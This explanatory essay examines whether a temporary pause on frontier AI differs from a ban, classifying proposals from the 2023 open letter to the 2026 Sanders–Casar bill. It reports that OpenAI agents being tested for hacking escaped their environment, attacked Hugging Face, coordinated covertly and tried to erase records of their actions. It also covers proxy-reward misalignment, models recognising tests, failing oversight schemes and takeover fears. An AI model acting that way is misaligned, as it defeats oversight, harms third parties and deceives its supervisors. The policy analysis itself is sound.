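# Whether a Temporary Pause on Frontier AI Development Differs from a Ban

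## What is the difference on paper between a pause, a ban and a slowdown?

A pause on frontier AI development halts a defined kind of work on the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day until a set date or until someone meets specified conditions. A ban has no built-in end and lasts unless someone repeals it. A slowdown, which its advocates now usually call pacing, makes AI capabilities grow more slowly than they otherwise would, without stopping any work outright.

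In 2023 thousands of scientists, business people and others signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause frontier development for six months. By 2026 company heads and government ministers were arguing over whether to restrain that development. Part of the argument is about words, because some opponents say a pause would simply be a ban.

### How developers build a frontier model

Most proposals for a halt target one stage of AI development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages roughly as follows. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which is the stage people usually mean by a "training run". The model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The training software runs billions or trillions of examples through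 the network and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power involved is usually called compute.

Pre-training produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. This stage takes less compute than pre-training but a lot of human labour. Developers then connect the model to other software, such as filters, web access, or tools that let it carry out long tasks on its own as an "agent", and deploy it. Deployment may mean a public release or use inside the company, where outsiders see very little of the system.

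A government that wants to stop this process can control chips more easily than ideas. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes a 2023 online debate about pausing AI. Most participants thought that in a successful pause, states would forbid models that use more than a set amount of training compute, such as the amount used for GPT-4, a leading OpenAI model of the time. States would enforce the limit by monitoring high-performance chips. But researchers have recently also made large gains by letting models reason for longer while in use, and a limit on training compute would leave much of that progress unaffected.

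### Why some experts want to stop it

One fear is loss of control, a term the safety report reserves for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised the concern long before anything like today's systems existed. Loss of control would require a system capable enough to undermine human control, a tendency to use its capabilities that way, and a setting that gives it the opportunity.

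The tendency can arise without anyone intending it. Developers reward behaviour as a proxy for the goal they have in mind, and the proxy is sometimes poor. In one experiment described in the safety report, AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but gave the right answer no more often than before. A model is "misaligned" if it has acquired goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to find ways to check whether they do. Checking is difficult because leading models now regularly recognise when they are being tested.

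The other fear is catastrophic misuse, where a user gets the AI to help with something terrible. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, mentions cyberattacks and bioterrorism in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Making the AI faithful to its user doesn't prevent misuse, so developers have to rely on refusals, filters and limits on who gets access.

Experts disagree widely about how likely the worst outcomes are. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Other experts find such outcomes implausible, either because they expect AI systems never to have the necessary abilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Hubinger's estimate and the low ones are all considered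 guesses. David Manheim, who argued for a moratorium in the 2023 debate, concluded that the two sides differed mostly in their predictions and hardly at all in their values; those who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing.

### Four features of a halt

Participants in the 2023 debate disagreed about what "pause" meant, and Manheim concluded that many opponents were attacking something other than what supporters proposed. Answering four questions clears up most of this confusion: what activity stops, whom the halt binds, what starts it, and what ends it.

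Proposals to halt AI development usually cover less activity than the word "halt" suggests. The moratorium in Manheim's *What's in a Pause?* (2023) would still allow the use of existing systems, academic research on current models, safety research that does not involve building dangerous systems, and new systems that reasonably demonstrate low risk. A ban could have the same scope, so covering only the most dangerous models is not evidence that a measure is a pause.

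A halt may bind one company, every company in a country, or every state that signs an agreement. Manheim criticized halts by a single company or country, arguing that others cannot be sure it will keep to the halt, and that if it does, the least responsible developers gain ground.

A pause can start on a set date or when a trigger is met. Some people in the 2023 debate favoured pausing just before AI becomes dangerous, which Astral Codex Ten calls a "surgical" pause, because alignment researchers learn more when they can experiment on advanced models. The drawback is that nobody may know when AI is about to become dangerous.

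Halts also differ in their exit condition, which is the date, event or finding that loosens or ends them. The pause proposed in the six-month letter had an end date. Another option in the same debate was to pause until governments had set up an agency to inspect new models, an event that governments can bring about themselves. A halt is harder to classify when it has no date and lasts until developers have shown that some safety condition is met. Supporters of this kind of conditional prohibition tend to count it as a pause, and opponents as a ban.

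| | What happens to the activity | Whom it binds | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A defined kind of development stops | One company, a country, or many states | A date or a trigger | A date, or stated conditions |
| Conditional prohibition | The same | The same | The same | No date; its own terms lift it once stated conditions hold |
| Ban | The same | The same | The same | Nothing in its own terms; only repeal |
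| Pacing | Development continues, and capabilities grow more slowly | The same | The same | It may need no end, since nothing has stopped |

Pacing differs from the other three in the first column, and company heads who favour it have stressed this. Amodei writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In his account, companies would take the time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, likewise says progress will stay rapid but should be slower than it could be.

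### One rule with three endings

A hypothetical rule bars any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, T. It binds every company in every country that signs it, and it starts on 1 January.

A ban on large training runs that starts on 1 January becomes a six-month pause if it includes the sentence "This rule expires on 30 June". A company planning a large run can then schedule it for July, and governments must agree again if they want to extend the halt.

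If that sentence is replaced with "This rule ceases to apply once the inspectorate finds that developers can train models above T safely," the rule becomes a conditional prohibition. How long it lasts then depends on who makes the finding, what evidence counts, and who has to prove what to whom. A lenient inspectorate might sign within a month, making the conditional prohibition shorter than the pause. An inspectorate that demands a proof nobody knows how to give will never sign, so the prohibition will continue indefinitely even though the text provides a way to end it.

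If that sentence is also deleted and nothing is added, the rule is a ban. Calling the ban permanent would still overstate it, because the governments that made the rule can repeal it.

On 1 January, a pause, a ban and a conditional prohibition would have the same effect in a data centre, because the same runs would stop and the same chips would go to other work. They differ in what happens if nobody takes further action. The pause lapses, while the ban stays in force, as does the conditional prohibition until someone makes the required finding. A conditional prohibition is therefore closer to a ban in its default outcome, although its text provides for an end, as a pause does. People who agree on every word of such a rule can thus still disagree about what to call it.

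The same rule produces a slowdown if the compute limit T rises over time and the rule's ending stays the same. Suppose that companies would otherwise quadruple the compute of their largest run every year, and that the rule sets T at the present level and lets it double every year. After three years, the largest run is 8 times its present size instead of 64 times, and nobody has had to stop training frontier models.

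Even under the ban version, a fixed T does not stop AI capabilities from improving. Training methods become more efficient every year, so a run just under T will produce a stronger model in five years than it does today. Legislators who wanted to hold capabilities still would have to keep lowering T.

One view is that a pause on frontier AI would in practice be a ban, however its text says it should end. The opposing view is that a halt with a workable exit condition differs from a ban, because people can meet the condition and development then resumes.

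Someone who thinks a pause amounts to a ban can accept everything above about drafting, because they are predicting that governments will keep renewing the six months or that the inspectorate will never sign. Matthew Barnett came close to this prediction in the 2023 debate, when he warned that a pause might be hard to control once it had begun and could last well past what its planners wanted. Manheim's proposal is a good test of the view that a pause differs from a ban, since his moratorium on each dangerous type of model would be "indefinite". He denied that this amounted to a permanent ban on future AI, because he expected safety experts to relax the rules for a type of system once they agreed that it was safe enough.

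Some people also misread the letter calling for a six-month pause as a ban on AI research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the letter, complained about this in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*.

### How the question became a political one in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets. METR, an AI research institute, investigated and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Early reports had mentioned only one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board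 while looking for a way past the hacking test. Some of the models also tried to delete or alter records of what they had done. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused parts of its frontier development. In the terms used above, this was a pause that bound one company and was triggered by an incident.

People disagreed from the start about how much to read into the incident. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the agent had not gone rogue but had cheated at the task it was given. He said this in July, before METR published the scale of the attack. His description is fair enough, but it isn't very reassuring. Attacking a third party to cheat on a test is a form of misalignment in which a system pursues a proxy for the intended goal, and such a system can do harm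 without rebelling.

*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) took a graver view. It came from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system outside the laboratory. In February the safety report had still judged that AI systems lacked the capacity for sustained autonomous operation that a loss of control would require. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control. Amodei concedes that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries about a swarm that is just as misaligned and more capable. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over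 the entire internet.

Amodei gives a second reason for slowing down, unrelated to Hugging Face. He writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because companies now use AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

Pressure for restraint came first from employees. In late July, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with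 our lives". Amodei published his essay within the week, proposing that companies and then countries coordinate a slowdown. Altman said he supported pacing, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Other company heads refused. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that each lab has its own reasons to move at a safe pace, because customers will not want misaligned agents and liability is a further deterrent. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown. Neither man objected to a company pausing its own work. Huang said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and should otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta had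 held back its own Muse agent for several months. The industry was divided in September mainly over whom a restraint should bind and whether companies should adopt it together or one by one.

On the day Coxon announced his departure, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent bluntly rejected a demand for a pause, Axios reported. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said. A few days later, Amodei deliberately avoided calling for one.

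## When would the halts now proposed come to an end?

People who call for a halt disagree about how it should end. Some propose a fixed number of months or years, and others set a condition that may take far longer to meet. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who introduced a bill in the US Congress in September 2026, want a pause on one class of AI systems and a permanent ban on another.

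### An open letter, a campaign, a draft treaty and a scenario

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols.

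The letter asked for a pause of at least six months and named no maximum, though people usually remember it as a request for six months. Elsewhere it says that developers should build powerful systems only once there is confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. If that sentence is the real exit condition, the letter proposes a conditional prohibition. But the sentence reads more naturally as a general principle, with the six months as the actual request.

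No leading lab paused, so nobody found out whether the six months would have been extended. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not commit to a pause. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company in July. No government imposed a moratorium. The episode shows that a letter cannot make companies stop, but it provides no evidence about what governments do when a pause is about to expire.

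PauseAI, a campaign group that started in the same year, wants an international treaty under which countries would stop training the most powerful general-purpose systems until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. An international agency would decide which training runs and releases to approve. Work on narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical scans, could continue. The group calls this a temporary pause, but it is a conditional prohibition, because it has no end date and would last until someone was satisfied about both safety and democratic control.

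In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, among others. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It says the prohibition should not be lifted before there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable.

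In one respect, this covers much less than the 2023 letter, since a company could train a model far more powerful than GPT-4 as long as it was not developing superintelligence. The ending is also vague. "Not before" rules out lifting the prohibition early but does not require lifting it once both conditions hold. A government could agree that the scientists had reached consensus and that the public supported going ahead, and still keep the prohibition without contradicting the statement. The signatories also left open who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

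News outlets reported the statement as a call for a ban. Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the two conditions quite well, but it fits less well with the statement's use of the word "prohibition".

A month later, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations (single arithmetical steps such as additions) and track AI chips to check compliance. It would also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer, to stop gains in training efficiency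 that a fixed compute limit would miss. People could go on using today's AI. The halt would last until AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, so this too is a conditional prohibition, as the word "premature" in the title indicates.

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is the only one of these to give a year for the restart. In its *Plan A* scenario, a pause begins in 2035 and development starts again in 2040. This five-year pause is ten times the six-month minimum in the 2023 letter. But the scenario's dates and research results are both invented, and a government copying the plan would still have to decide whether to write 2040 into law or wait for some finding about safety.

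### A ban and a pause in one bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would "permanently ban" superintelligent AI and "temporarily pause" advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, according to the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September, citing the attack on Hugging Face among their reasons, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They introduced it on 23 September. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

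The bill's permanent ban on developing superintelligence would bind everyone under US law, and only a later Congress could end it, by repealing or amending the act. The bill would also direct the US government to seek agreements that stop superintelligence from being developed in other countries. Such agreements would extend the ban without releasing anyone from it.

The ban's scope depends on how it defines superintelligence, and the sponsors seem to have changed that definition during September. The early summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill as introduced dropped "match". Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports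 that a system qualifies if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

Even the later version sets a lower bar than the usual meaning of "superintelligence." The bill would outlaw a system that is slightly better than people at 60% of cognitive tasks and worse at the rest. Few researchers would call that system superintelligent, because it does not greatly outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The definition as Stan gives it also leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or with an expert in each field, which could decide whether current systems meet it.

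The pause covers "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. This threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but still low by the standards of the leading companies. If one AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a data centre with 100,000 such chips reaches it in roughly three days. The pause would therefore affect far more than a handful of record-breaking training runs, though it would not cover smaller systems. When the bill came out, Casar stressed that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

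The pause would start at once. The published descriptions agree that it would not end until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence existed and had made its rules, but they differ on details that could matter a great deal to a company waiting to train. The early summary required the regulator to be "up and running", with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Stan reports that the department must be fully staffed and must have set clear rules. A department could be up and running without being fully staffed, even with half its posts vacant. If the stricter wording governs, a president or Congress that liked the halt could prolong it by leaving jobs unfilled, and a hiring freeze unrelated to AI would have the same effect.

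Either way, the end of the pause depends on the government's own preparations. Unlike the halts in PauseAI's proposal and the *Statement on Superintelligence*, this pause can end without developers proving that a model is safe or a panel of scientists agreeing that the alignment problem is solved.

Companies would face new restrictions after the pause ended. According to Stan, the department would have to charter every company that developed or sold advanced AI. Companies would have to submit plans before development and, as Roll Call describes it, get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Safety, which plays no part in ending the pause, would then be considered for each model. A company could therefore still be waiting for approval after the pause was over. Refusing one company would still differ from halting all of them, since a competitor with a better safety case could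 get approval in the meantime.

Sanders had already sponsored a halt that would be much harder to end. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on building or upgrading AI data centres. The bill's heading, in the official U.S. Senate text (2026), describes a moratorium that lasts until Congress enacts a law to safeguard the public from the dangers of AI. But according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, the operative clause keeps the moratorium in force until Congress passes such a law and that law "expressly terminates the moratorium".

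The data centre bill's extra requirement, that a later law expressly end the moratorium, removes most of the difference between the moratorium and a ban, since Congress can end any ban by passing a law that says so. Even if Congress passed a thorough AI safety law, construction would remain illegal unless that law also ended the moratorium. Under the September bill, officials can end the pause without another vote in Congress.

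### Would the ban cover AI that already exists?

Besides superintelligence itself, the bill targets systems with what it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes the bill's definition of these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, and would count a company's internal use as deployment.

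Stan describes one such trait, a system's ability to modify itself, only as a warning sign. But Reason and Roll Call both report that the bill would ban systems with these traits, and Casar himself drew attention to that ban when he presented the bill. The accounts from Reason, a critic, and Roll Call, a neutral news outlet, are more persuasive than Stan's passing remark about a summary.

The first trait on the list is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Schlangen argues that current systems already have it, citing the sponsors' own press release for the bill. In it, they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another trait on the list. If both statements are true, leading AI companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect.

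A press release is weak evidence of what a statute means, because sponsors tend to exaggerate the danger they want to address and courts would look at the text first. The text is also open to interpretation. A system might count as automating AI research only if it can do the whole job without people, from choosing a question to checking the result, and "greatly" might mean a tenfold speedup.

The case also has support beyond the press release. According to Reason, METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development. Schlangen concedes that people could dispute whether a doubling is "great". Roll Call lists the ability to deceive humans as another precursor trait, and there is evidence of it from outside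 the laboratory. To show that a current model can deceive people, a prosecutor could cite Axios's report that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

The sponsors do not appear to have answered Schlangen directly. The nearest thing to a reply is Casar's assurance, given two months before the article appeared, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. He was correcting a cruder claim, made in a widely read post on X on the day of the announcement, that all AI development in the United States would be paused. He was right to correct it, because many small or specialised systems fall below 10²⁵ operations and have none of the six traits. But Schlangen's complaint is about the most capable systems, which Casar's assurance does not address.

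A supporter could also accept the complaint. The sponsors cite what current models can do as a reason for the bill, so they may well have meant to cover those models. This position is coherent, but it is hard to square with calling the measure a temporary pause on advanced AI, because the precursor ban is not temporary and it prohibits possessing existing models as well as new ones. A company could keep running its current models under a pause on development, but a ban on possession would oblige it to switch them off, or perhaps to remove the offending ability, if that can be done reliably.

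What the end of the pause would allow therefore depends on how the dispute over scope is resolved. Once the act had passed and the department had hired its staff and published its rules, the pause would no longer stop a company with a new charter from starting a run of 10²⁶ operations. But if the models of 2026 already accelerate AI research enough to fall under the precursor ban, a stronger general-purpose model almost certainly would too, and the company could not lawfully build it. In that case, the pause would end for large models with none of the listed abilities but become a ban for frontier AI.

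The penalties make this worse for developers because they apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A company often learns what a model can do only after training it. If executives knew that the previous model could speed up research a little and then trained a much larger one, a jury might well find that they had been reckless. Cautious companies would probably stay somewhat below the level of ability they thought the law allowed.

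If "automate" and "greatly accelerate" are read more narrowly, the bill works more as its sponsors describe it, with a real pause on large systems and a ban further out. Schlangen's broad reading is more plausible for the text as he quotes it, particularly because one trait is enough. Legislators could settle the question by giving each trait a measurable threshold, or by letting the department exempt systems it has reviewed.

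### Which texts are pauses and which are bans

It seems more useful to classify a halt by what would end it than to require an end date before calling it a pause. A halt is a pause if it ends on a set date, or if officials can end it by completing a task such as staffing a department. It is a conditional prohibition if somebody must first conclude that advanced AI is safe, and a ban if only new legislation can end it. If an end date were required, the 2023 letter would be a doubtful case and the bill's pause would not qualify.

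| Text | What it stops | Whom it binds | How long | What ends it | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter (2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI labs, voluntarily at first | At least six months | Passage of time, with no stated maximum | Pause |
| PauseAI's proposal | Training of the most powerful general-purpose systems | Countries that sign a treaty | No date | Knowing how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | Conditional prohibition |
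| *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) | Development of superintelligence | Nobody specified | No date | Not before scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Conditional prohibition |
| Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues (2025) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and dangerous research | Member countries | No date | AI development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe | Conditional prohibition |
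| *Plan A* | AI development, within a scenario | Nobody; it is a scenario | 2035 to 2040 | Restart in 2040 | Pause |
| Sanders–Casar bill: superintelligence | Building or deploying it | Everyone under US law | Permanent | Repeal or amendment | Ban |
| Sanders–Casar bill: precursor traits | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with any listed trait | Everyone under US law | No end date | Repeal or amendment | Ban |
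| Sanders–Casar bill: advanced AI | Development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations | Developers under US law | No date | The new department has its staff and rules | Pause |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez data centre bill | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Builders in the US | No date | A later law that expressly ends it | Ban in effect |

The bill's advocates and critics often use one word for both of its halves. Its title contains only "Ban". On the day he announced it, Sanders posted on X that the world needed "an immediate global PAUSE" on advanced AI development and that his legislation would do that. But the bill would bind only people under US law, and the pause is only its temporary half. NPR also used the softer word "pause" in the headline of its interview with Casar, *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (Fadel, 2026).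 Sanders called it a slowdown as well. "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down,'" he told Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, though in his statement on the bill he insisted that easing off the gas pedal was not enough and that one had to hit the brakes.

Opponents treat the whole proposal as a ban. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid technological progress, responded in a statement that "banning advances in artificial intelligence" would be a profound mistake (ITIF, 2026). He listed medical breakthroughs and lower costs among the benefits that would be lost. This is a reasonable objection to the precursor ban if that ban is read broadly. A pause would delay those benefits, so anyone who objects to it on the same grounds also has to argue that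 the delay would be long or permanent.

The distinction between a pause and a ban changed the verdict of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry. He had no objection to Sanders's post. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) writes that he could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years, until there are much better ideas about regulation and alignment, and that he wants a federal AI agency. But he opposed the bill because it contained a permanent ban that the United States would adopt alone. He wrote before the full text came out, but nothing in the later reports suggests that the sponsors made the ban temporary.

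Some supporters of the ban may not want it to be permanent. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the Associated Press that a ban on developing superintelligence would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future". A conditional prohibition would be enough for someone who wants that. Casar has been moving in a similar direction. In early November he posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, and a few days later he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on it should be a priority for the next Congress. He said the bill would keep companies from letting recursive self-improvement go unabated "until we have better control on the situation".

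## If a halt lasts until AI is shown to be safe, can it ever end?

People who say that a pause on frontier AI would in practice be a ban seldom spell out the whole argument. A fair reconstruction has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A pause differs from a ban in practice only if it will end, or if it is easier to live with while it lasts.
2. If a pause lasts until someone shows that AI is safe, it will never end, because nobody can show this during the halt.
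3. If a pause has an end date, or a condition that people can meet, it will not end either, because governments will keep extending it.
4. While it lasts, a pause takes the same monitoring and policing as a ban.
5. Therefore, a pause on frontier AI is in practice a ban.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. It needs all three of its premises, which are that the exit condition is impossible to meet, that temporary halts become entrenched, and that a pause and a ban are enforced in the same way. If nobody can meet a safety condition but governments do let dated halts lapse, then a conditional prohibition is in effect a ban, but a six-month pause is not. Identical enforcement shows very little by itself, because a prisoner would prefer six months to a life sentence even if the cell and guards were the same.

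Some people think a safety condition is impossible to meet because of how anyone gets evidence about a new technology. That is a more ambitious claim than one about whether governments will let a halt lapse, which depends on politics, or whether they can police it, which depends largely on chips and inspectors.

### Does someone have to build superintelligence to show that it is safe?

Dean Ball has argued this most clearly. He helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. In November 2025 he debated the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute. The transcript is in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

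Ball argues that researchers cannot find out whether superintelligence is safe by speculating about it. They have to "build the thing to some extent" and study it in a constrained setting, which a prohibition on development forbids. So either nobody runs the experiments and the evidence never comes in, or a government authorises one group to run them. Ball expected the second outcome and disliked it, because that group would have a monopoly and might become a "global governmental cartel of some kind".

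But the halt could end if an authorised group gathered the evidence. Ball objects that this would concentrate power, and supporters of a halt should take that seriously. The objection shows only that someone needs an exemption from the halt to meet the exit condition, not that the condition is impossible to meet.

Ball had raised the issue a month earlier in an exchange on X, which the blogger Zvi quotes at length in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Ball wrote that he would have stayed silent if the signatories had only said "we shouldn't do this ever". The phrase "until proven safe" concerned him because he did not understand how existing research could proceed under it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, was surprised because he had assumed the clause was a concession to people like Ball.

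Ball's preference for "never" over "until" makes sense on one reading, though it looks odd at first. "Never" is a moral declaration that doesn't commit anyone to setting up institutions, while "until" implies that somebody will run a research programme and somebody else will judge the results. On that reading, Ball thinks a halt with an exit is different from a ban and worse than one.

The word "proven" was also Ball's; the signatories asked for broad scientific consensus. Scientists often reach consensus without proof, for instance that a vaccine is safe enough for children. Zvi, who also signed, doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things.

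Tegmark replied in the debate that other industries already work this way. A company that wants to sell a medicine or an aeroplane must first satisfy independent experts that the benefits outweigh the harms. Under his proposal, legislators would list the harms that society will not accept, such as help with biological weapons or the overthrow of the government, and each company would have to show that its system was unlikely enough to cause them. The law would not define superintelligence. His best example was the nuclear reactor, which he said a company may start building only after calculating that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

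Ball answered that regulators don't normally ask anyone to prove a negative. The US aviation regulator asks for positive statements about a plane's parts, for example that the metal in a turbine blade meets a certain technical standard, rather than proof that the plane will never crash. He doubted that anyone could write such statements for a system that can do almost anything. Tegmark agreed about planes and said that the government ultimately wants a number, such as the average flying hours before a failure.

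By then neither man was arguing that proof should be required. Ball said he would be open to guarantees from AI companies based on "empirical evaluations", depending on the details. Tegmark said he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, under which a company would have to make a good quantitative case before launch that its system will not overthrow the US government. Ball thought Tegmark was now proposing licensing, and said in his closing statement that Tegmark had spent little time defending the actual prohibition.

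Most of Tegmark's examples concern permission to sell a product, whereas the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on development. A drug company makes a drug, tests it on small and then larger groups of patients, and only then applies for approval. If drug law worked like the *Statement*, nobody could make the drug until doctors agreed that it was safe.

Requiring developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, rather than before they build it, would let them gather evidence by testing it, but would also give up much of the protection. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July escaped during a test, and a more capable system could do its worst damage before its developers applied to release it.

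The reactor is a better analogy because it needs permission before it is built. Engineers can calculate the risk of a new reactor because they have run earlier ones, often smaller, and have tested pumps and valves separately. The people who built the first reactor had no such record. It is therefore possible to have good evidence about a machine before it exists, as long as there are similar machines to learn from.

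Tegmark's own research suggests that a reactor-like standard would keep superintelligence off limits for a long time. He and three students studied a popular plan for controlling it, in which AI systems help people supervise successively more capable ones. In their most optimistic scenario, he said, control failed 92% of the time. A one-off failure rate isn't directly comparable to a yearly meltdown risk, but a plan that fails this often would fall far short of any reactor-like standard.

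### Evidence that does not require a finished superintelligence

Ball's objection is strong against exit conditions that require proof that a finished superintelligence is safe before anyone may build it. It doesn't affect several other conditions, such as a calendar date or the staffing condition in the Sanders–Casar bill, because neither requires evidence about safety.

Some companies have already tied the end of a pause to safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches a critical risk threshold and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. If a model seems to make a catastrophe newly possible, Meta says it will pause while it investigates whether other barriers would still prevent the harm. It would add interim protections, model the threat, update its framework and continue investigating. Development can resume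 when the controls are good enough, without Meta having to prove anything about all future AI. The weakness is that Meta judges its own controls and has a large financial stake in the result.

A proof can also cover something smaller than an AI system. *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) describes having a neural network write ordinary software along with a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification. People would then run the software instead of the network. The method succeeded 82% of the time in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean, though these figures are a year old and probably low by now. Writing the specification is harder. Programmers can state precisely what it means to sort a list, but nobody can yet do so for what it means for a general-purpose agent to leave people in charge.

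That leaves evidence from weaker systems, which is what most safety researchers collect. They test a model, strengthen the safeguards, build a somewhat more capable model and test again. An exit condition could follow the same steps, with each approval covering only the next increase in capability. Ball's objection would then be much weaker, because each proposed system would be only somewhat more capable than one that already exists.

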